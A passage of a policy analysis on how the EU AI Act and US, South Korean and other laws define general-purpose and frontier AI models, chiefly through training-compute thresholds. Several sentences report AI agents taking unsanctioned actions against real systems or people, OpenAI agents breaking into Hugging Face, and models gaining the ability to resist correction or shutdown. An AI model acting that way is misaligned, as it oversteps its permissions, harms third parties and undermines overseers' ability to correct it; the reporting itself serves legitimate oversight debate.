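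### When actual generality overrides the number

Paragraph 20 of the guidelines allows exceptions to the criterion. A model that meets it is not GPAI if, "exceptionally", the model lacks significant generality or cannot competently perform a wide range of tasks. A model can also be GPAI without meeting the criterion if, exceptionally, it has significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. In its published answers to common questions, the European Commission says the criterion is "not an absolute rule".

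All six corrections in the worked examples take a model out of the class. The final guidelines have no example of a model that is included despite missing the criterion. The draft had one, a model trained only on speech that performed about as wide a range of tasks as a text model, but the final criterion covers speech. The most likely candidates now are general language models slightly below 10²³ FLOP, such as the 3.8-billion-parameter model from the annex. It has almost four times as many parameters as recital 98 mentions, and it was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, a large amount of data by most standards. The recital therefore suggests that the rules apply to this model, while the guidelines suggest that they don't.

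The exceptions make the test fairer, since it would be absurd to regulate a transcription model as general-purpose just because training it took a lot of compute. But they also make the law less certain. A provider whose model falls below the compute threshold cannot assume it is exempt, and a provider whose specialised model exceeds the threshold must judge for itself whether the model is narrow. That judgement involves the same difficulties of counting tasks and setting a standard of competence that the threshold was meant to avoid.

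It is also unclear who bears the burden of proof when someone disputes whether a model is GPAI. The draft called the criterion a "rebuttable" presumption, which suggests that whoever disagrees with the resulting classification must produce evidence. The European Commission replaced this with "indicative criterion", although one later paragraph still refers to the threshold at which a model is "presumed" to be GPAI. For the 10²⁵ tier, the Commission has a procedure for contesting the classification and places the burden of proof on the provider. The guidelines contain no equivalent procedure for the basic GPAI class.

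The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A court could disregard the 10²³ figure and apply Article 3(63) directly. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that ignores them risks fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

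In practice the uncertainty affects fairly few providers, because a broad language model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is clearly covered and a small model that does a single task is clearly not. A company with a model in between can comply just in case, which may be cheaper than arguing that the model isn't covered, since the basic duties are mostly documentation. This is less attractive for a small firm with several borderline models, or for one that would rather not publish a summary of its training data.

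### One model or several

After training a model, developers usually refine it, compress it, merge it with other versions or train smaller models on its output. A legal duty to document "the model" therefore needs a rule for when a modified or derived model counts as a new one.

The European Commission considers a model's life to begin at the start of the large pre-training run. If the same provider develops the model further, before or after release, it is still the same model. For example, a company that pre-trains a model, turns it into a chatbot and later releases a version with better coding skills legally has one model. It must keep one set of documentation up to date rather than start again with each release. If the model is in the most capable tier, the company must also assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life.

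The Commission's rule is simpler than the draft, under which a provider's own changes could create a distinct model if they used more than about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. It also differs from the Joint Research Centre's framework, which lets evaluators score a fine-tuned version separately. Separate scoring is less suited to paperwork than the Commission's rule, but it is better for measuring abilities.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

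Many companies adapt models that others have trained. The European Commission regards such a company as the provider of a new GPAI model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

This is a high bar. One language model in the annex has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, using about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. A third of that is about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so a company retraining all of the model's parameters would need about 12 trillion tokens to reach it. A firm that adapted the model with 100 million tokens of its own documents would use less than a hundred-thousandth of that. Under the draft's fixed threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 300 billion tokens would have been enough.

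The Commission made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute. A fixed threshold would treat two companies differently for making the same change to models of different sizes.

If the modifier does not know how much compute the original developer used and cannot estimate it, it must use a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model belongs to the most capable tier. Modifiers have a good reason to ask developers for their compute figures, because these fallback figures are usually stricter than the normal rule, since most GPAI models exceed the relevant threshold. In the example above, a company without the original figure would become a provider at 3.3 × 10²² FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

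A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added, unless the model is in the most capable tier. In that case, the modifier takes on the tier's risk duties and has to notify the Commission. Customers commonly fine-tune a model through the developer's online service. The developer may still control the weights, so it may not be obvious which of them has modified the model, and the Commission leaves this to case-by-case assessment.

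The Commission accepts that few modifications met the criterion in 2025 and describes it as "primarily forward-looking". A more serious problem is that the threshold of a third of the original compute measures how much work the modifier did, not how much the model changed. According to the AI Office's draft, pre-training still accounted for the vast majority of the compute in the most advanced models. Post-training therefore took a small share, even though it can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Another company could presumably have done all of the post-training and stayed far below the threshold. The underlying test of "significant change" could still apply to that company, but the Commission's published answers suggest that modifiers become providers only when they exceed the compute threshold.

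### Does compute track breadth?

The formula for training compute does not account for the variety of the training data, so a trillion tokens of weather readings count as much as a trillion tokens of encyclopaedias, novels and computer code. The European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and its own hard cases show why, since a chess model and a broad language model can have the same training compute. The output condition distinguishes some such models, and the rest require case-by-case judgement.

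Compute is a more plausible guide to generality among models that all learned from broad collections of text, because a larger model trained on more text can usually do more things competently. But the annex does not test this, since it lists the compute of eight models and gives no task results. The list supports the claim that developers typically use about 10²³ FLOP or more to train models of around a billion parameters. The further claim that such models are general comes from recital 98, which offers no evidence for it.

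Two of the models in the annex illustrate the problem:

| | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²³? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | Yes |
| Larger model | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | No |

The smaller model is above the threshold because its developer used about 11 times as many tokens. It is not possible to tell from these figures which model can do more. The larger one might well be more general, and under recital 98 the classification is reversed, because the smaller model has fewer than a billion parameters.

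Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, weakens the link further. The small model can gain many of the larger one's abilities, but its developer does not count the compute used to train the larger one. The DeepSeek model that outscored a much larger Llama model in the Joint Research Centre's tests may be an example, although that comparison was based on size rather than compute.

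A fixed threshold also captures different kinds of models over time. The draft's 1.1-billion-parameter model was trained on 3 trillion tokens, whereas some models of similar size in the final annex were trained on 36 trillion. As developers use more data, small models cross the threshold without necessarily gaining a broader range of abilities. Better training methods let developers reach the same level of ability with less compute, so capable models can fall below it. It is hard to say which effect will dominate, and the Commission presents 10²³ only as typical for models at the time of writing.

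Compute seems to work as a rough filter for scale. Makers of very small models can see that the rules probably don't apply to them, and models in the most capable tier easily pass the threshold because that tier starts a hundred times higher. Near the threshold, compute is poor evidence of how many tasks a model can do. The Commission could measure how poor by testing models on both sides of 10²³ and publishing the results, which would be fairly inexpensive because the models are small. It has said that it may take benchmarks into account in future.

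### The rules in late 2026

The first major revision of the AI Act left the definition unchanged. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments intended to simplify the Act, and the amendments entered into force on 27 July. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, has the same wording for Article 3(63) as before. The European Commission does not appear to have revised its guidelines either. Its website still offered the July 2025 version in May 2026, and there was no sign of a new one by early December.

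The amendment that attracted most attention postponed the duties for many high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, but not the duties for GPAI models. Another amendment gives the AI Office exclusive power to supervise an AI system built on a GPAI model if the same company or corporate group developed both, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Whether a model counts as GPAI can therefore determine whether the AI Office or national authorities supervise the products its developer builds on it.

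The duties for GPAI providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats a provider's later versions of its model as the same model, so a 2026 update to one of these older models seems to get the later deadline too.

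The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, whose firm represents GPAI providers, infers in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects companies to have already checked their models against the criteria for GPAI and systemic risk. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. Both companies' main models are clearly general-purpose, so these inquiries are unlikely to clarify where the boundary lies.

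A company that wrongly decides its model is not GPAI may remain at risk of a fine for years. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

It is less clear how the AI Office would discover the mistake. Providers estimate their own compute, and a provider whose estimate is just below 10²³ FLOP has no duty to report it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which The Future Society and other organisations urged the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, including those about compute. The letter concerns the most capable models, where the stakes are higher, and checking hundreds of smaller ones would take many more people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the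 EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for GPAI supervision by 2030.

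## Singling out the most capable models

A language model trained with slightly more than 10²³ FLOP can draft a letter, translate it and answer questions about history. Hundreds of other models can do the same, and a general model of that size is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon. Lawmakers have therefore set a second, higher threshold, above which developers have duties concerning severe risks.

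This line exists because the most serious dangers seem to come with new abilities. Schwab and colleagues note that successive generations of GPAI models have gained abilities their predecessors lacked, including giving meaningful help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, hacking offensively, and resisting correction or shutdown. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed 19 events across ten evaluation runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Weaker models may misbehave just as readily, but they are less able to break into systems.

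The main laws of this kind all identify the most capable models by training compute. The EU sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, while California, New York and South Korea use 10²⁶. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, falls between these thresholds, as Meta put its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### The EU's systemic-risk tier

The AI Act calls its upper tier "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". In EU law, systemic risk is large-scale risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models and can spread through the products that other companies build on them. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The *International AI Safety Report* instead uses "systemic risk" to mean risk from widespread deployment across society.

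Providers in this tier must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The exemptions for open-source models do not apply to them.

A model enters the tier if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act provides for benchmarks and other technical tools to measure capabilities, but the Commission had not specified any when it published its guidelines in July 2025. In practice, the main test is training compute. The Act presumes that any GPAI model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities.

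A developer must estimate a model's total training compute before starting the large pre-training run. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it made the estimate. If the estimate is lower, the developer must track the model's compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, because later fine-tuning could raise the total above the threshold.

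The compute count is broader than the one for ordinary GPAI models. It covers pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of any training data that is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It must also count the compute behind any existing weights that it merges into the model or uses as a starting point. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning, and the training of a "parent" model whose output it uses for distillation.

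A provider that thinks the presumption is wrong can send its arguments with the notification. It might use actual or forecast benchmark scores to show that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission does not accept good safeguards as an argument, because it regards them as a way to manage systemic risk, not as proof that the risk is absent. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, though it can reconsider if the facts change substantially.

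The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include compute, the number of parameters, the types of input and output, how many tasks the model can do without further training, and its reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once a provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Six months after a designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

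This power helps to fill a gap in the notification rule. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the model turns out to be as capable as any in the world. Under Article 51, the model is in the tier and the company has all the duties that come with it. But unless the Commission adopts further tests, only compute triggers the duty to notify, so the company need not tell the Commission that the model exists.

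### A moving bar and a fixed number

In the Commission's view, a model has to do more to qualify as having high-impact capabilities as the most advanced models improve. The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, however, stays the same until the Commission changes it through a delegated act, which lets it adjust parts of a law without passing a new one. Article 51 requires the Commission to do this "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. The official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, current to 27 July 2026, still has the original number.

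When negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP was close to the compute used to train the leading model, GPT-4, which outside researchers estimated at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, now puts leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP. A high figure helps his argument against a 10²⁵ threshold in US law. But even if his figure is three times too high, a new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would be far behind the leading models, and the Act would still presume that it was one of them.

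The provider of such a model would have a good case for an exemption, but would have to make it when notifying the Commission. The guidelines allow repeated reassessments for designated models, but describe no equivalent for a model that enters the tier through the compute presumption and later falls behind.

*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold and that it had not committed to doing so. It isn't obvious that the Commission should raise the threshold. If a model can help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen in 2026, it can still do so in 2029, however many better models exist by then. A rising threshold makes sense for dangers that fade as society adapts. Hacking is partly like this, because software companies can fix the flaws that an older model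 can find. Defences against pathogens take much longer to build, so a fixed threshold is safer for dangers of that kind, although it covers more models every year.

### The American and South Korean thresholds

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI made the figure of 10²⁶ prominent. It required companies to report to the federal government when they trained certain powerful models with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators reused the number.

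California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" (quoted in Regulatory Oversight, *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements*, 2025). Because the law counts integer operations, developers can't avoid it by training with whole-number arithmetic. The law defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. This test of generality is much like the EU's and just as vague. A weather model would probably not qualify as a foundation model, however much compute the developer used.

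The compute count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a frontier model and, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework has to cover assessments before release or extensive internal use, the role of third parties, the security of unreleased model weights and the response to safety incidents, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). A smaller company that trains a model above the compute threshold has lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about each new frontier model.

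A law that covers a model may not cover everything the model does. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to California, the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold in the state's AI safety law, SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

New York's legislature passed its own frontier law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and models distilled from a frontier model at a cost above $5 million. California's definition does not mention distilled models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, according to AEI's *Regulating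 the Frontier* (2026).

South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the threshold to a government decree, which sets it at 10²⁶ FLOP of cumulative training compute. The threshold applies to AI systems rather than models. Companies responsible for systems that meet it must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and have a process for handling safety incidents.

| Law | Training compute | Test of the developer's size | Status in December 2026 |
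|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | None | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million, for most duties | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ FLOP | None | In force; no fines for at least the first year |

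The American rules could change soon. In November, the California governor's office announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). In Washington, a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would for three years override state laws on developing AI models. Nobody has formally introduced it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

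### How many models cross each line

Developers often keep their training compute secret, so counts of models above a compute threshold are estimates. Epoch AI, a research group, had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. That October, the Carnegie Endowment reported that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded 10²⁶. By April 2026, according to Bertuzzi, tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ in the following months. Based on published estimates, Schwab and colleagues found that neither Mistral in France nor Cohere in Canada had trained a model at California's threshold by 30 July 2026.

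Both groups will probably grow quickly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. They also considered a relative threshold covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far, which would add a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. This would keep the group small, but a developer could not be sure whether its model was covered without knowing how much compute its largest rival had used.

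The growth of the lower tier has already caused a political dispute in the United States. Anthropic has drafted a federal safety bill that would treat models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes Sacks as objecting that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to "true frontier companies".

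A rough calculation gives his objection some support. In one of its worked examples, the European Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip performs up to 989 trillion operations per second and achieves half of that in training. At this rate, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours. If a company rents the chips for $2.50 an hour each, the training run costs about $14 million, which many venture-funded start-ups could afford. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, which few of them could afford. These figures exclude staff, data and failed experiments, so the full cost of a competitive model is considerably higher.

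Such a law's effect on the start-ups it covers depends on what it requires of them. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damages, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Few start-ups would ever have a model blocked on those grounds, so their main burden would be the cost of compliance.

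### What training compute misses

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill that also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. He objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it targeted. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. His objection still applies, because compute measures what went into training a model, and several factors can make that an unreliable guide to what the model can do.

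Distillation is one way to make a model more capable with little extra compute. In the Joint Research Centre's tests, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model outscored the largest Llama model. DeepSeek started from an open model that Alibaba had trained on about 18 trillion tokens. The standard formula gives roughly 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for that training, about a twenty-fifth of Llama's total. DeepSeek then trained the model on answers from its much larger R1 model, which took little extra compute. The EU's threshold therefore covers the Llama model but not the DeepSeek model, even though the DeepSeek model was stronger on the four abilities tested.

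Counting the parent model's compute would not have changed this. DeepSeek used only about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train the model underlying R1, which was among the best reasoning models in the world when it appeared in January 2025. At that time, a provider could have had one of the strongest models available and been below the EU's threshold without understating its compute.

Post-training also weakens the link between training compute and capability. Developers count the compute they use for it, but a small amount can produce a large improvement. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques such as teaching a model to use tools or adding scaffolding, and estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement as each one. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase, and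 some more than a twentyfold one, while fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could perform some tasks as well as one trained with 10²⁶. The estimates come from particular benchmarks, so the gains may not carry over to other tasks or add up when techniques are combined.

None of these laws counts the compute that a model uses when it answers a question. Many recent models reason at length before they reply, and they often do better with more time. The software around a model also affects how well it performs, as GPT-6 Astra's very different scores with two harnesses showed. Customers can buy more computation or write better software after release, so a model's abilities may grow without any change that would require its developer to recalculate.

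Better algorithms affect every model that developers train after discovering them. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that a fixed threshold will drift away from the level of ability it was meant to capture, and says that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. It gives no source, but the figure matches a 2020 estimate by OpenAI for image recognition. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found a faster rate for language. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The two rates have very different consequences over four years:

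| Efficiency doubles every | Improvement after four years | Compute for what once took 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 8 times | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 8 months | 64 times | 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

At the faster rate, by 2029 a developer could match a model that only just met California's definition in 2025 while staying below both California's threshold and the EU's. If the danger comes from a fixed level of ability, legislators should lower the thresholds over time, but most of the political pressure is to raise them.

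### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these limits. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should use compute to decide which models to examine more closely, and other evidence to decide what the developer must do. Compute suits the first task because it is easy to calculate and roughly predictable before training starts. A regulator could also check it against records from the company that supplied the chips.

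*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* reaches a similar conclusion. It regards training compute as the most attractive of the thresholds based on development cost, but favors combining it with other measures. SB 53 more or less follows this approach. Compute and revenue determine which companies must have a safety framework, and the framework must describe how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

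If a filter includes too many models, regulators can limit the harm by keeping the initial duties light and letting providers argue for an exemption. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because nobody may examine it. The European Commission can designate a model that the filter missed. California has no such power over individual models, and its Department of Technology can only recommend each year that the legislature update the definitions. DeepSeek's R1 was on the market within months of its pre-training, so an annual review followed by a new bill would probably be too slow for a similar case.

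Some people would rather not use a numerical threshold. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities, with no fixed threshold for parameters or compute, and acknowledges that the boundary depends on tools, permissions and operating conditions. This is sensible for a report, which can discuss any model its writers choose. A law that used such a definition would need official tests of dangerous abilities, and these would have the same problems as tests for generality, including developers' incentive to make their models look weak.

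Capability tests would still be useful after the compute filter has reduced the number of models to examine. A regulator with 30 models to examine can use the best available tools on each one and have experts in biology and cybersecurity spend weeks on it, which it could not do for every GPAI model on the market. The EU's original design allows for this, but the Commission first has to decide which tests to use.

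### Regulating developers instead of models

Another proposal, made by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, is to regulate the companies that build the most capable models rather than the individual models. They argue that many of the dangers come from a developer's overall conduct, such as how it guards its model weights or uses unreleased models in its own research. Regulating the company also avoids the question of whether a fine-tuned or distilled version is a new model. They suggest spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger, because it would cover the largest laboratories and exclude most start-ups.

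The choice of measure affects which companies a law covers. SB 53 uses revenue, so a laboratory could raise billions of dollars from investors, train a model with 10²⁷ operations and still avoid most of the duties because its sales were low. A retailer with high revenue that trained one such model would have all of the duties. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) counts the decision about which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

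A California bill introduced in December 2026, SB 27, would use spending instead. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill defines a "very large frontier developer" as a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, including compute and pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Such a company could use only a set percentage of its compute for frontier research and development. It would also have to wait for a set period after a model's weights last changed before using the model to automate that research. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

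Limits of this kind would be difficult to apply one model at a time, because they concern how a company divides its chips among all its projects. The bill keeps a compute threshold, but a company that spends $1 billion a year on frontier research can easily afford a training run that reaches it, which costs about $14 million. The spending test therefore almost always determines whether a company is covered.

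The main objection to regulating only large developers is that capable models spread beyond them. A small team could download an open model, fine-tune it for hacking and publish the result without approaching $1 billion in spending or 10²⁵ FLOP of its own compute. Rules for the original developer might still help, for instance by requiring it to test, before releasing the weights, what others could do with them. After release, the AI Act's designation power is one of the few existing tools that could apply to the modified version, provided the Commission found out about it and it was still general enough to count as GPAI.

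## How other countries define the class, or do without

Few governments single out AI models by training compute. Most of those with rules on GPAI rely on a written description or the kind of content a model produces, and many of their binding laws do not define the class. The best evidence comes from the August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues, which covers twenty jurisdictions that have to govern advanced models built elsewhere.

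### The twenty-jurisdiction study

The study covers "AI middle powers", meaning jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have some influence over how people use the models. This excludes the United States and China, which host frontier developers. Five of the jurisdictions are in Europe (the EU itself, France, Germany, Switzerland and the UK) and six are in Asia and the Pacific (Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan). The others are Brazil, Canada, Chile, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

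Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official legal databases and the websites of ministries and regulators, using the same search terms everywhere. They collected "instruments", which include laws in force, bills, guidance and national strategies. An instrument qualified if it defined GPAI or a recognised part of it, such as generative AI or foundation models. It also qualified if it addressed risks specific to GPAI in one of four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting things and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. Merely using a term like "foundation model", or giving it as an example of AI, did not count as defining it. The researchers excluded defence and national security.

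This produced 101 instruments with 382 relevant provisions. Anthropic's Claude Opus found candidate passages in much of the material and suggested how to classify them. A researcher then checked each one against the original text. Outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction.

### Six dimensions and five routes

To compare definitions, Schwab and colleagues broke the idea of GPAI into six dimensions. Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one definition, and the table shows how many of those seventeen mention each dimension somewhere.

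| Dimension | Jurisdictions that mention it (out of 17) |
|---|---|
| Large scale, in parameters or training compute | 5 |
| Ability to perform a variety of tasks | 11 |
| Training on vast amounts of unlabelled data | 13 |
| Use as a foundation for other AI systems | 7 |
| Advanced performance | 5 |
| High potential impact, through market reach and risk | 3 |

Only the second dimension is generality in the ordinary sense. South Korea mentions four of the six dimensions but not generality, even though it is one of the few countries with a compute threshold.

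The study also recorded how each definition brings a model into scope. There are five routes, and a definition can combine them:

- **Description:** the model matches a written definition.
- **Threshold:** the model crosses a number, such as an amount of training compute.
- **Use context:** coverage depends on how or where someone deploys the model.
- **Designation:** a public authority names the model.
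- **Output:** coverage depends on the type of content the model produces.

Fifteen of the seventeen jurisdictions use only description, output or both. The EU and South Korea add a threshold and a power of designation, and South Korea also considers the context of use.

Schwab and colleagues argue that thresholds are easier to harmonise than descriptions, because two governments can agree on a number but have nothing to align when each law depends on whether a model fits a description. This seems too pessimistic, since governments can copy each other's wording. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI, for example, took its definition of an AI system from the OECD. But each country's regulators and courts would still have to decide which models fit the shared wording.

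### Where the definitions are

Of the 101 instruments, 42 define GPAI or an equivalent. Only five of the 20 binding instruments do, compared with 37 of the 81 non-binding ones. The five are the EU AI Act, South Korea's AI act and its implementing decree, an Australian online safety standard, and a Brazilian resolution on the use of AI in courts.

Part of the explanation is probably that a guidance document or national strategy has to introduce its subject to readers, so it often includes a glossary. A statute needs a definition only if someone's duties depend on whether a model belongs to the class, and many of these statutes regulate conduct instead. A law against sexual deepfakes, for example, can describe the forbidden images without distinguishing a general-purpose model from a narrow image generator. The lack of a definition is a defect mainly where a law is meant to place duties on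 developers of GPAI models, and hardly any of these laws try to do that.

The 42 instruments contain 52 definitions. Just over two thirds of these never mention the ability to do many tasks, and many list types of content instead. Counting definitions that cover more than one term, 27 define "generative AI" and only eight define "general-purpose AI".

This result depends partly on which definitions the researchers counted. Eighteen of the 52 address none of the six dimensions because they define generative AI only by what it produces, and one could reasonably say that they define something else. If they are excluded, about half of the definitions mention a variety of tasks, which is a much less striking figure. To check whether such definitions had distorted their findings about legal duties, Schwab and colleagues excluded the 12 instruments that had qualified only through a definition of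 this kind, and the overall pattern became slightly clearer.

The comparison between jurisdictions has a more basic weakness because the researchers built their six dimensions partly from the EU AI Act, and the EU is also in the sample. The EU is the only jurisdiction to cover all six, but Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of dimensions favoured it. They also chose the jurisdictions deliberately rather than at random, so the percentages do not describe the world's laws in general. They relied on AI-assisted translation for texts in Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean. The finding that most of the binding instruments lack a definition is less vulnerable to these problems because it requires only reading 20 documents.

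### Governing without a definition

A government can regulate GPAI without defining it by working through existing supervisory bodies. A quarter of the instruments apply to a single sector, such as finance, health or elections. Israel's authority on money laundering, for instance, tells firms to file a report when the use of generative AI or deepfakes makes them suspicious. South Korea's financial regulator asks companies to report AI incidents that might spread through the financial system. Neither document defines the class of AI it covers, because the regulator already knows which firms it is addressing.

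This is quick, and it can be effective even without a new law, since a bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance can expect questions about it. But the duty covers only firms the regulator already supervised, and it often depends on the kinds of events that mattered before AI, such as a data breach, a service outage or a suspicious transaction. If a model fails badly without causing one of these, nobody may have to report it. These sectoral rules also rarely apply to the companies that train models. Of the 97 provisions in sectoral instruments, only four concern evaluation of the GPAI model itself, and none is enforceable.

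The same is true of much of the binding law. The UK's twelve binding provisions are all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none places a duty on providers of GPAI models. Across the sample, 85 of the 382 provisions are binding, and ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions. The study's abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models, but its detailed findings list one such duty, in Article 30 of South Korea's act.

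These governments may have good reasons for focusing on use. They cannot license or tax a developer in California or Hangzhou, but they can regulate the hospitals and banks that buy its products. Schwab and colleagues cite AI policy writer Anton Leicht as arguing that such countries should concentrate on how people deploy models. Governments can also put pressure on companies without binding law. Japan has no binding instrument in the study, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The study mostly records what official texts require, so it does not show how often this happens elsewhere.

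### Defining AI by what it produces

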